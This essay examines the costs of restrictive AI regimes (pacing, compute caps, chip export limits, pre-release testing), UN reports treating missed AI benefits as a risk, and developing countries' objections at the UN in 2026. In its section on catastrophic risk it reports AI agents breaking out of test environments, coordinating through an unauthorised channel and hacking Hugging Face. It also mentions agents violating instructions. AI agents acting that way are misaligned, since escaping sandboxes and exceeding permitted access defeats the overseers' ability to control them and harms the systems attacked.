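# Being left behind as an AI risk, and what restrictive AI regimes would cost in lost benefits

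## What a restrictive AI regime is and what it could make people miss

On 23 September 2026, Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the UN Security Council that his government took calls to slow the most advanced AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). He said a safety agenda could turn into a strategy of technological exclusion if a few set the pace while restrictions held the others back (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026).

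Many people in this dispute accept that AI could do both great good and terrible harm. They disagree about what to do when a rule that lowers the chance of harm also delays or withholds the benefits, and about who gets to decide. Few governments raised AI at the UN until recently. In the General Assembly's debate that September, 128 of 194 statements mentioned it, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Days before the session opened, Secretary-General António Guterres had named runaway AI and deepening inequalities as existential threats, alongside the climate crisis. A rule aimed at runaway AI could deepen those inequalities, which is roughly what worried Dar.

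### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Unlike tools built for one job, such as reading X-rays, these models can write software, answer medical questions and plan long tasks. A model at the frontier this year will probably be an ordinary product before long, so a limit on new frontier models need not take away the AI that people already use. The limit delays or prevents whatever newer models would have added.

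Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The incidents of 2026 fall well short of that. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack hurt no one and did little economic damage, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes it as a warning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly might be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He puts the cost of this at possibly hundreds of billions of dollars, and says the potential damage would keep growing after that.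 A loss of that size would be a disaster, but not yet a catastrophe as defined above. Predicting a catastrophe requires extrapolating further, and there is much more room to disagree about the odds.

A restrictive regime is a set of national or international rules that slow or cap the development of advanced AI, or limit who may build, buy or use it, for the sake of safety or security. The term excludes ordinary rules on products made with AI, such as the approval of new drugs. A person can favor tightening one kind of rule while loosening the other. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for example, Amodei calls for binding regulation of frontier models and faster approval of the medicines they may help to find.

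Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative someone gives up by choosing a course of action. If a government spends its budget on a road instead of a clinic, the lost clinic is the road's opportunity cost, even though it appears on no invoice. The opportunity cost of restricting AI is the health, income and learning that people would have had without the restriction. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He also believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, well used, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Anyone who holds both beliefs and still favors the delay accepts that it may mean losing some of AI's benefits, conceivably including a very large number of lives, for the sake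 of safety.

How much benefit would be lost is a separate question, because delaying models by a year would not necessarily delay cures by a year. Amodei points out that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process. A better model does not by itself shorten that process.

### Limits on development

The most direct restriction falls on the companies that train frontier models. Pacing, the word Dar picked up, means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work and oversight can catch up. Amodei made the best-known call for it in September 2026, and he says it does not mean halting training or technical progress. He had seen little sense in the pause that some campaigners proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying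 human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because of the Hugging Face attack and because AI was becoming better at helping to build the next generation of AI, which he says has sped up progress drastically since about the summer.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access of the kind an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee are the precedent.
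2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, a step that slows nobody down but would let outsiders check a slowdown if companies or governments later agreed on one. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea of pacing, but none of them helped fill in the details, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). On 10 November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms, *AI firms sign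 Macron's Paris Call* reports (Stanciuc, 2026). The French safety group CeSIA objected that the document lacks enforcement power. Shutdown mechanisms are also meant for systems that have gone wrong and don't limit how fast anyone builds the next one.

Other proposals would limit how much computation can be used to train a model. Training takes a countable number of arithmetic operations, and for more than a decade more computation has generally made models more capable. A treaty could therefore cap the number of operations, and inspectors could in principle check compliance by tracking chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards extinction as the likely result of building superintelligent AI with present methods, published a draft agreement in November 2025 that would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The research group Epoch AI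 estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twenty times as many, so the limit is below what companies had already used. People could keep using existing models that the parties considered safe.

The difference between these two ideas matters for estimating lost benefits. Amodei says progress under pacing would "still seem fast". With a ceiling at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, most of the benefits people hope for from future models would have to wait until the parties raised the limit, or come from something other than larger training runs.

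### Limits on chip exports

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, most of them of American design, and this gives one government an unusual hold over everybody else. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department issued a rule known as the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted the world into three tiers:

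- Eighteen close allies and partners could buy advanced chips with few limits.
- Countries under a US arms embargo, China and Russia among them, could buy practically none.
- Everyone else, well over a hundred countries, faced national caps. India, Brazil and Kenya were in this group, and so were Poland and Switzerland.

Each country in the capped group had a basic allowance of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards it. A government could double its allowance by signing an arrangement with Washington on security and export policy, and companies that met American security conditions could apply for separate, larger quotas. The rule is one of the clearest written examples of gatekeeping, meaning that a few states or companies decide who else may have a technology. Its stated aim was mostly national security, and it also covered exports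 of the most powerful closed models.

The caps never took effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The department kept the controls on chip sales to China that date from October 2022. Some people whose main concern is safety also support chip controls. Amodei lists them among the measures that Anthropic and other advocates pressed for in earlier years, when stronger regulation seemed out of reach.

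### Limits on who may use a model

A government can also keep a finished model out of people's reach by blocking its release. Amodei proposes that frontier models, like aircraft, should have to pass technical tests before they reach the public. An independent tester would examine every model above a threshold of computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that failed. A reversal would be a new kind of loss, because it would take away something people had already begun to rely on. Anthropic published the plan as a proposal for US legislation, but much of its effect would fall abroad. If the US government kept a model off the market, people in Kenya would go without it too, although they don't elect the Congress that would write the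 law.

The other way is to release a model to some people and refuse it to others. Companies already do this without any treaty. Anthropic already barred customers in China and other countries it does not serve, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to any firm majority-owned by companies from those countries, wherever the firm operates. It gave legal, regulatory and security reasons. A firm in Singapore with a Chinese parent may therefore be unable to use Claude, while other firms in Singapore can.

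### The appeal of September 2026 and the American refusal

Two days before Dar spoke, Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an appeal that tried to address both fears. The appeal, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, has 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

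The signatories write that all of this should happen "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", but they give less detail on how. They specifically ask governments to secure scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation for every region, which would help a country judge a model but would not give it chips or a subscription. Their proposal is also a mild restriction. Testing can delay a release, but the signatories name no ceiling, and convening states is a much weaker step than stopping a company.

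Neither the United States nor China signed at the launch. On 22 September President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, and that he would not stifle the growth of a technology he called bigger than the industrial revolution, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). A day later his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with a new global structure, and invited "our allies and partners" to share in the benefits, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that every country should be free to choose its AI technology, and urged governments to promote open-source models, which anyone can download and run.

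The United States rejected international control of AI, but it has been quite willing to restrict AI by itself, and its chip controls are the most consequential limits any government has so far placed on other countries' access. A binding global limit is hard to imagine without American consent, because so many of the leading companies are American. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told Stokel-Walker that the power to slow AI down lies with a handful of companies and the few governments that host them. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, expects the UN to make no material difference in the short run. Still, the Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. In November the governments behind the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl, affirmed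 a shared interest in AI that is both safe and "widely available to all".

### Three things a country can be shut out of

Speakers raised "exclusion" throughout that week in New York but meant different things by it, as the statements Jahangir and Hendrix collected show. South Korea's president wanted to make sure that no country or person misses AI's fundamental benefits, and Bangladesh's prime minister asked for affordable access, among other things. Both were concerned with *using* AI, and so with whether a clinic, a school or a farmer can get a good model at a price they can pay. India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop its own models, which is about *building* AI and requires chips, electricity, data and engineers. Barbados wanted rules that every state has had the opportunity to shape, and South Africa asked for an African stake in them. These demands are about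 *deciding* the rules, and a country could make them even if it never meant to train a model.

A remedy for one of these may not help with the others. For instance, Kratsios offered other countries the use of AI by inviting them to share in its benefits, but he rejected a new global structure, so they have no more say over the rules than before.

Restrictions can be just as selective. If the American chip rule of January 2025 had taken effect in India, it would have held back AI development but left most everyday use alone, at least until Indian demand outgrew the computing power available to serve it. A student in Chennai could still have used ChatGPT, because the model runs in data centres that the Indian cap did not cover. An Indian company that wanted 100,000 chips to train a rival would have been limited by the national cap, unless it won a separate quota or India reached an agreement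 with the United States. By contrast, Anthropic's ownership ban keeps Chinese-owned firms from using Claude but does not stop Chinese laboratories from building their own models.

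## How UN expert reports came to count missed benefits as a risk

In 2023, an advisory group of experts brought to the UN the worry that people could suffer from too little AI as well as from bad AI. A European group had named the problem five years earlier. The wording and the explanation of why people miss out changed at each step, so anyone who cites the idea against a restrictive regime should know which version they are citing.

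### Underuse in 2018

In *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) described four things AI could do for people: free up their time, extend what each person can do, extend what whole societies can achieve, and help people cooperate on problems such as climate change. They argued that in each case a society gains an opportunity by using AI well, runs a risk by overusing or misusing it, and incurs an opportunity cost by underusing it.

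They blamed underuse on fear, ignorance, misplaced concerns and overreaction. Their examples were heavy-handed or misconceived regulation, too little investment, and a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. This version is the most useful one for opponents of a restrictive regime because it partly blames regulation.

Floridi and colleagues define underuse as falling short of AI's potential for what they call "the wrong reasons", and they assume that "use" means good uses. A government that holds back a model because the model really is too dangerous gives up some benefits, but it isn't underusing AI in this sense. So people have to settle whether a restriction was justified before they can call it underuse, and that is usually what they disagree about.

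The paper is also inconsistent about whether underuse is a risk. It first says that only overuse and misuse create risks, while underuse creates opportunity costs. A few sentences later, it calls underuse out of fear "a broad risk". The UN's experts adopted the second view.

### "An excess of caution"

In October 2023, Secretary-General Guterres convened his High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence for one year. It had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations, and they served in a personal capacity. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had co-written the 2018 paper. The idea may have reached the body through her, though other members could easily have arrived at it independently.

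The members published their first findings that December, in the *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023). After several pages on misuse, they turned to what they called missed uses, which meant failing to use and share AI's benefits "out of an excess of caution". They gave the example of schools, where AI might raise worries about children's privacy and teachers' autonomy. But hundreds of millions of students lack good educational resources, so keeping AI out of classrooms may have downsides too. The members wanted AI governance to consider how missed uses affect economic and social development.

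As with the 2018 definition, the word "excess" assumes the answer. Caution is excessive only if the danger did not warrant it.

### The definition in the final report

The version that people now cite comes from the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024. It defines missed uses as "failing to take advantage of and share AI-related benefits" because of either a lack of trust or missing enablers, such as capacity gaps and ineffective governance. The definition no longer includes excess of caution as a reason.

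For example, a doctor may ignore a sound diagnosis from software she has no reason to trust. A clinic may lack reliable electricity or staff who understand what the tool can and cannot do. Hospitals may hold useful records but have no agreed rules for sharing them. The UN AI Advisory Body focuses mostly on capacity. By its count, none of the top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country, though it says the ranking is only a rough proxy. About half of the leading health data sets came from a dozen organisations, ten of them in North America.

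The change of wording implies a different remedy. If people miss out because governance is ineffective and they don't trust the technology, rather than because of too much caution, they may need more governance, not less caution. A safety rule that made AI more trustworthy could then reduce missed uses. The UN AI Advisory Body leans toward this view throughout, and warns in its summary that AI's opportunities may never appear, or may reach only a few, if AI is "left ungoverned". Between the two reports, the body received more than 250 written submissions and held 18 sessions with outside experts, any of which might have prompted the change.

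The summary implicitly counts a missed use as a risk. The paragraph after the definition begins by saying that AI also brings "other risks", which makes sense only if the members thought they had just described one.

### Sorting risks by who could be hurt

The way the UN AI Advisory Body classified risks helps explain how it came to count a missed benefit as one. It sorted risks by who or what is vulnerable. Lists of AI risks are normally organized by what goes wrong, such as a biased decision, a cyberattack or a weapon that picks its own targets, but the body called a complete list of that kind "a fool's errand" because AI and its uses change too quickly. Sorting by vulnerability was meant to make policymakers ask who is at risk, where, and who should answer for it.

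Box 4 of the final report applies the method under four headings: individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment. "Underuse of AI" is listed under the economy, alongside power concentration and technological dependency. The next item is "Overuse of AI", which the members also call technosolutionism, roughly the habit of turning to technology whatever the problem. The interim report had listed underuse and overuse as a single item.

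A real merit of asking how people could fare badly in a world with AI is that the answers include underuse, such as a farmer never getting a forecast. A list of malfunctions would leave this out, because nothing has malfunctioned. But Box 4 doesn't estimate the probability or size of any risk. It lists underuse, without an example, alongside lethal autonomous weapons and loneliness, and has no separate entry for human extinction or loss of control over AI systems. The box is therefore good evidence that the body regarded underuse as a risk, but it gives no evidence of how that risk compares with a catastrophe.

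### What the experts were asked

The UN's technology envoy ran two surveys for the body. The first, the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, was open from 13 to 25 May 2024, and 348 experts from 68 countries answered. The organisers invited people from their own networks and kept adding others from regions that are often neglected in such surveys. The sample was split almost evenly between Western and other nationalities (175 to 173), but it was not random, so the results can't be taken to represent the opinion of AI experts in general.

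The main question was how concerned people were that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. Some 71% were concerned or very concerned. The UN AI Advisory Body then reports their concern about 14 particular areas, including these:

| Area of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to the integrity of information | 78% |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% |
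| Inequalities from unequal control and ownership of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors | 72% |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised groups | 67% |
| Unintended autonomous actions, such as loss of human control | 42% |

The survey's 14 items don't include underuse, although the organisers based their list on the same classification as Box 4. The nearest item is inequality, which is about wealth and power becoming concentrated among a few people. Someone could worry a lot about that without thinking that anyone was missing a useful tool. The organisers didn't ask experts about missed benefits, so the survey can't show that experts regard them as a serious risk.

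Its result on loss of control also needs careful reading. The 18 months ended in November 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face, and experts who gave a low score for the near future may still have been very worried about the longer run. On a scale from one to five, experts from outside the Western group rated their concern about unintended autonomous actions at 3.28 on average, against 2.95 for the Western group, one of the larger gaps in the survey. This doesn't fit the common view that rich countries worry about runaway AI while poor countries worry about missing out.

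The second survey, an opportunity scan, followed between 9 and 21 August. The organisers invited more than 1,000 people and 121 replied, from 38 countries. Only the 78 who reported specific knowledge of poorer countries answered questions about them, and the number of answers to any one question was usually smaller. The survey asked only about positive effects. One question was by when a major positive impact would be likely, meaning a chance of at least 50%. These are the shares who said within three years or sooner:

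| Area | High and upper-middle-income countries | Lower-middle and low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Faster scientific discovery | about 70% | 28% |
| More economic activity | about 50% | 32% |
| Progress on the Sustainable Development Goals | 46% | 21% |

The Sustainable Development Goals are the UN's 2030 targets for poverty, health, schooling and other areas. About four in ten experts thought AI was at least ten years from having a major impact on these goals in poorer countries. 34% believed AI was so far having no positive impact on health in those countries, and 38% believed the same of education. Two in three expected AI to do nothing to reduce inequality in the next three years.

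These answers support the fear that poorer countries will get less out of AI. They also suggest that those countries would lose fairly little from a restriction in the first few years, because most of the experts didn't expect AI to bring them a major benefit by then. But the experts answered in 2024, and models have improved a lot since.

Around 70 respondents also rated 13 barriers that make it harder for poorer countries than for richer ones to benefit from AI. Poor infrastructure came first, closely followed by lack of computing power. Lack of access to existing models came eighth, and lack of international governance and standards came last, though it still averaged 3.71 out of 5. If the ranking is right, limiting chip exports would worsen a bigger barrier than withholding a finished model would.

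Over-regulation is not one of the 13 barriers, but the organisers wrote the list, so its absence doesn't show that the experts thought rules were harmless. The question was also about why poorer countries do worse than richer ones, and a worldwide cap on frontier models could deprive rich and poor countries alike of large benefits without appearing in the answer.

### How much weight the report can bear

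The UN's own experts count missed benefits as a risk, but their text falls well short of warning against restrictive safety rules. Their definition names mistrust, lack of capacity and poor governance as the causes. Businesses, including small firms in developing countries, came closest to complaining about regulation when they told the UN AI Advisory Body that fragmented rules and inconsistent standards raise their costs. That is a reason to make rules consistent, whether they are strict or lax.

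The body also gives no figure for missed uses. It refers to projections that AI could significantly increase global output but doesn't say by how much, and the losses from going without AI would be harder still to estimate. *The underuse of AI in the health sector* criticises the OECD, the G20 and the European Parliament for not having published an assessment of these opportunity costs either. It does cite an estimate that underuse of technology in health care may cost Italy between 1% and 2% of national output. But that figure covers all technology and includes wasted journeys, traffic and pollution, so AI's share could be small.

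The members were also wary of inflated promises. In a footnote to their list of AI's benefits, they asked for rigorous assessment by experts in each field and a thorough look at trade-offs and alternatives. By this standard, a ministry that wants to count the lives an AI tool would save should first show that the tool would do more good than spending the same money on nurses.

Members of the UN AI Advisory Body met people who feared extinction and people who expected boundless benefits, and wrote that they did not know which future was more likely. They considered only near-term opportunities and risks. Within those limits, they decided against an international AI agency, saying that nobody had yet made the case for one with powers to monitor and enforce. They wrote that such calculations "may" change (in the summary) or "will" change (in the main text) if the risks became more acute and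 the stakes for opportunities rose.

The UN experts also suggested what might trigger a rethink: the prospect of uncontrollable AI systems, systems that nobody can trace back to a responsible person, company or state, or signs of superintelligence. They warned that waiting for the threat to emerge may leave too little time to respond. This passage makes the report an odd authority to cite against ever restricting frontier AI, even if it is debatable whether the incidents of 2026 meet any of these conditions.

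### Worse off than what?

Even with better figures, it would still be an open question whether a benefit that never arrives is a harm. Harming people means, roughly, making them worse off than some baseline. Suppose tuberculosis kills 1,000 people a year in a district. A new AI model would help nurses catch the disease earlier and prevent 100 of those deaths next year, but a restriction keeps the model out until the year after.

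If harm is measured against the past, the restriction has harmed nobody, because a thousand people died last year and a thousand die this year. Being left behind is then a harm only when it makes people worse off than they were before, which can happen. The UN AI Advisory Body reproduces a chart from the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private investment, that lists the end of the traditional route to growth through exports among AI's risks for emerging markets. A garment worker who loses her job to an automated factory abroad is poorer than she was. But her loss comes from other people's use of AI, so slower progress in AI might help her.

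Economists usually compare the outcome with what would have happened otherwise. By that measure, the restriction causes 100 deaths. But the world without the restriction also contains whatever danger it was meant to prevent. This hardly matters for a diagnostic tool, but it matters a great deal for frontier AI as a whole, because someone AI would have cured might still have died in a catastrophe.

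A third baseline is what people are owed, which depends partly on why they missed out. If the clinic could pay for the model and the company was willing to sell it, a government that stopped the sale has done something to the patients. If the clinic never had electricity, the patients miss the same benefit and also die, but nobody blocked it. Many people judge the first case more harshly, although someone who thinks rich countries owe poor ones a working clinic may not. The advisory body's definition covers both cases. Most of its examples resemble the clinic without electricity, while the losses from a restrictive regime would mostly resemble the blocked sale.

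Calling a missed benefit a risk makes no difference to someone who simply adds up expected gains and losses, but it matters under principles that give harms or risks a special status. The UN AI Advisory Body's interim report invokes one of these, the precautionary principle, in the form that scientific uncertainty about risks should not paralyse governance. This favours early restriction if only AI's dangers count as risks. If missed benefits count too, there is uncertainty on both sides, and a government can't use the principle alone to decide which way to err. It is probably sensible to count every forgone benefit as a real loss, to call it a "harm" only when someone blocked it or owed it, and to give it no extra weight just because it is labelled a risk in a UN document.

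### The scientific panel's report of July 2026

The advisory body had recommended a standing scientific panel, and the UN General Assembly created one in 2025. The panel has 40 members, including its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. It published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, in 2026.

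The panel describes AI as very unevenly distributed. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but adoption in the global South lags far behind. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and everyone else 13. The panel also repeats a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI.

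Like the advisory body, the United Nations panel thinks that access alone achieves little. In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness, and has saved thousands from going blind. This was possible because a care network already existed to treat the people whom the screening identified. The panel also warns that most of the evidence on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking settings. The benefits that people in poorer countries miss are therefore likely to be the hardest to estimate.

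The larger change from 2024 is in the treatment of loss of control. The advisory body had discussed it mostly in its closing thoughts on what might one day be necessary. The panel puts it in the executive summary, immediately before a paragraph on how unequally AI's risks and wealth are spread. The panel writes that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and effective risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It says that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that evidence of AI agents violating their instructions is accumulating.

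The summary does not rank the two concerns, and the panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. But the panel's members see that the two interact. They note that countries in the global South are especially vulnerable to misuse of AI because they have less capacity to withstand it, so a country can lack the benefits and face the dangers at the same time.

The reports also discuss open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. A hospital can run one on its own machines, so its patients' data stays there and no foreign company can cut off its access. But the developer also can't see or stop a criminal who runs a copy with the safeguards removed. The United Nations panel expects national security concerns to restrict access to the most powerful models in any case. It suggests wider access to computing power, support for regional development, and investment in more languages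 for the countries that this would leave dependent on others.

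## What developing states say about exclusion and slowing AI

The UN's experts did not speak for governments, but governments expressed their own version of the worry in two General Assembly resolutions in 2024 and again in their speeches of September 2026. Together, the resolutions and speeches contain a serious argument against letting a few states set limits on AI, but a much weaker one against the limits themselves.

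### The two resolutions of 2024

The United States led the work on resolution 78/265 on AI, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. American diplomats had consulted more than 120 countries, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The US representative told the Assembly that AI poses many existential challenges but could also help everyone "make up lost ground" on the Sustainable Development Goals.

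In the UN General Assembly resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), governments resolved to bridge the AI divide, the gap between and within countries in access to AI and in the ability to gain from it. They also stressed that the standard of safe, secure and trustworthy AI should "promote, not hinder" fair access to its benefits, particularly for developing countries. A government that used safety as a pretext for keeping AI to itself would go against a text it had approved.

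But the same governments called on one another to stop using AI systems that pose undue risks to human rights, especially the rights of vulnerable people, and they recognised that AI without adequate safeguards could itself widen the divide. Even in 2024, some of the pressure for more caution came from the South. A commentary from the South Centre (2024), a think tank set up by developing countries' governments, criticised the resolution for not sufficiently recognising the risks, including the risk that very intelligent systems might take control.

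China led the second resolution, 78/311, which had American support and more than 140 sponsors. The UN General Assembly adopted it by consensus on 1 July 2024. *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) says that member states should enjoy "equal opportunities" in designing, developing and using AI, and that developing countries need help so that they "will not be further left behind". The American text had also mentioned helping developing countries take part in AI development, but equal opportunity is a higher standard, which cheap access to an American chatbot would not meet.

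Resolution 78/311 addresses restrictions most directly where it calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told reporters that American measures did not foster one, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. He was objecting to a newly proposed US Treasury rule that would restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. China was the main target of American technology controls, so the clause served Chinese interests at least as much as those of poorer countries. The clause also covers only "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, so a government that blocked a model for failing a safety test could argue that the clause did not cover that model.

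Neither resolution is binding, and neither deals with slowing frontier AI. In Resolution 78/311, governments said developing countries fall behind because of poor connectivity and a lack of skills, much as the UN's advisory body did soon afterwards. The governments asked for money, training and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves the owner of the technology free to refuse.

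### What governments asked for in September 2026

Two years later, AI agents had broken into outside systems and the heads of AI companies were talking about pacing. Governments had a more definite restriction to react to, and their demands were sharper. Here are eight of them, as Jahangir and Hendrix, Geo News, Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026) and Premium Times' *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly* (2026) recorded them:

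| Government | Using AI | Building AI | Deciding the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Affordable access and skills | Technology transfer | |
| Barbados | | | Rules that every state has had the chance to shape |
| DR Congo | | A role beyond that of "mere users" | An adequate part in writing standards |
| India | | Each nation's own models | |
| Malaysia | | Partnership in innovation | An end to decisions that others make elsewhere |
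| Nigeria | Better health care, schools and farming | Partners for its young engineers and entrepreneurs | |
| Pakistan | Equitable access | No restrictions that hold others back | UN forums with universal participation |
| South Africa | | Technological development in Africa | An African stake in the rules |

Almost no developing state asked only to use AI, though Bangladesh came close. Its prime minister, Tarique Rahman, feared that today's digital divide would become tomorrow's AI divide, and most of the remedies he proposed would help people use modern technology. The prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, similarly said that the digital divide "cannot become an intelligence divide", but her government asked for more. Foreign Minister Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner told the Security Council that developing countries should not be reduced to using technology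 designed elsewhere, or simply receive standards that they had not adequately helped to write. Suminwa also brought up cobalt. Her country mines most of the world's supply, which may give it some bargaining power that Bangladesh lacks.

Malaysia's complaint shows that a country can host AI infrastructure and still feel shut out. Foreign Minister Mohamad Haji Hasan said the global South could not just become a destination for data centres while others made the decisions. He also objected to developing countries supplying the water, energy and land for these centres while most of the economic gains go elsewhere.

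India made the clearest claim to a right to build AI. Foreign Minister S. Jaishankar defended each nation's right to its own models and said countries should be able to choose rather than follow a single path, according to IANS's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026). He also warned that misuse of AI was sharpening bias. A year earlier, an Indian diplomat was blunter, telling the Security Council that countries should avoid "stigmatisation of technologies" and that access for developmental uses "must not be restricted" (George, 2025, *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*).

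That principle is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. A model that helps a chemist in Hyderabad find a drug may help somebody else make a poison, and no one can release it for only the first use. A regime can test the model, add safeguards or check who is using it, but each of these restricts access a little. In another statement, the Permanent Mission of India itself listed safety alongside computing power, data and skills as things every country needs for the world to close the AI divide.

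### The shared argument in premises

Most of these speeches draw on the same argument, although no speaker set it out in full. It goes roughly like this:

1. AI will drive economic growth and improve public services. *(Empirical)*
2. Countries that start late will fall further behind. *(Empirical)*
3. Restrictions on advanced AI will hold back countries that are already behind. *(Empirical)*
4. The states and companies already ahead will set those restrictions. *(Empirical)*
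5. So much of the loss will fall on people who had no say. *(Follows from 1 to 4)*
6. It is unjust to impose serious losses on people who had no say. *(Moral)*
7. So restrictions of this kind are unjust. *(Follows from 5 and 6)*

This is a good argument, and one can make it without denying that AI is dangerous. But it depends on four empirical premises, and some have weaker support than the speakers suggest.

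Premise 1 is a forecast, and the forecasts that Dunya News mentions range from a century's worth of development in a decade (the World Bank) to about 4% extra output in sub-Saharan Africa over ten years (the IMF). Both assume favourable conditions.

Premise 2 is plausible for building AI. Engineers and investors tend to go where the leading companies already are, and those companies now use their models to help build the next ones. The premise is less obvious for using AI. Many people in Africa got a mobile phone without having had a landline, and they arguably gained by arriving late, because others had paid to develop the technology.

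Premise 2 is also in tension with the complaint about slowing down. In both 2024 resolutions, governments said that developing countries struggle to keep pace with the "rapid acceleration" of AI. If they struggle because the leaders are moving too fast, slowing the leaders should help.

The reply is that people can suffer an absolute loss as well as a relative one. If good weather forecasts reach a farmer in Malawi two years late, she has gone two harvests without them, even if farmers in Iowa waited just as long. That is an absolute loss, and premise 1 is enough to establish it. Falling behind is a relative loss, because it also depends on what happens in Iowa. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone could narrow the gap between countries while leaving people in all of them worse off than they would have been without it (setting aside any catastrophe it prevented). Speakers who talk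 only about the divide omit the absolute loss, which is the stronger part of their case.

Dar, Pakistan's foreign minister, stated premise 3 more carefully than most when he warned of a few setting the pace *while* restrictions held the others back. His warning fits the American chip caps of January 2025 quite well, since they limited India and Kenya but not the United States. A limit on frontier training that in practice applied only to a handful of American and Chinese companies would still delay what other countries could buy, but it would not hold them back relative to the leaders.

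Premise 4 also fits some restrictions better than others. One government wrote the chip caps. Under Amodei's pacing plan, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on limits first, which is uncomfortably close to what Dar was warning about. Premise 4 would fit a treaty negotiated by the whole UN less well, because Belize could take part in the negotiations. But the United States has rejected that route, so the restrictions most likely to exist soon are the ones that premise 4 fits best.

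The moral premise, premise 6, also applies to the risks of AI, which Dar told the Security Council "would be borne by all" if AI were uncontrolled. If it is unjust to impose losses on Pakistanis without asking them, it is also unjust to impose a risk of catastrophe on them that way, and no company consulted Pakistan before training a frontier model. The premise therefore gives Pakistan a claim to be heard on whether companies may build dangerous systems as well as on whether anyone may stop them, but it does not favour faster development.

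If every premise is true, a restriction imposed in this way would be unjust, but not necessarily wrong on balance. Governments could make it fairer by sharing the decision or paying for the losses. Someone who thinks the danger is great enough might also accept the injustice, as people accept some unfairness in an emergency.

### Where the governments disagree

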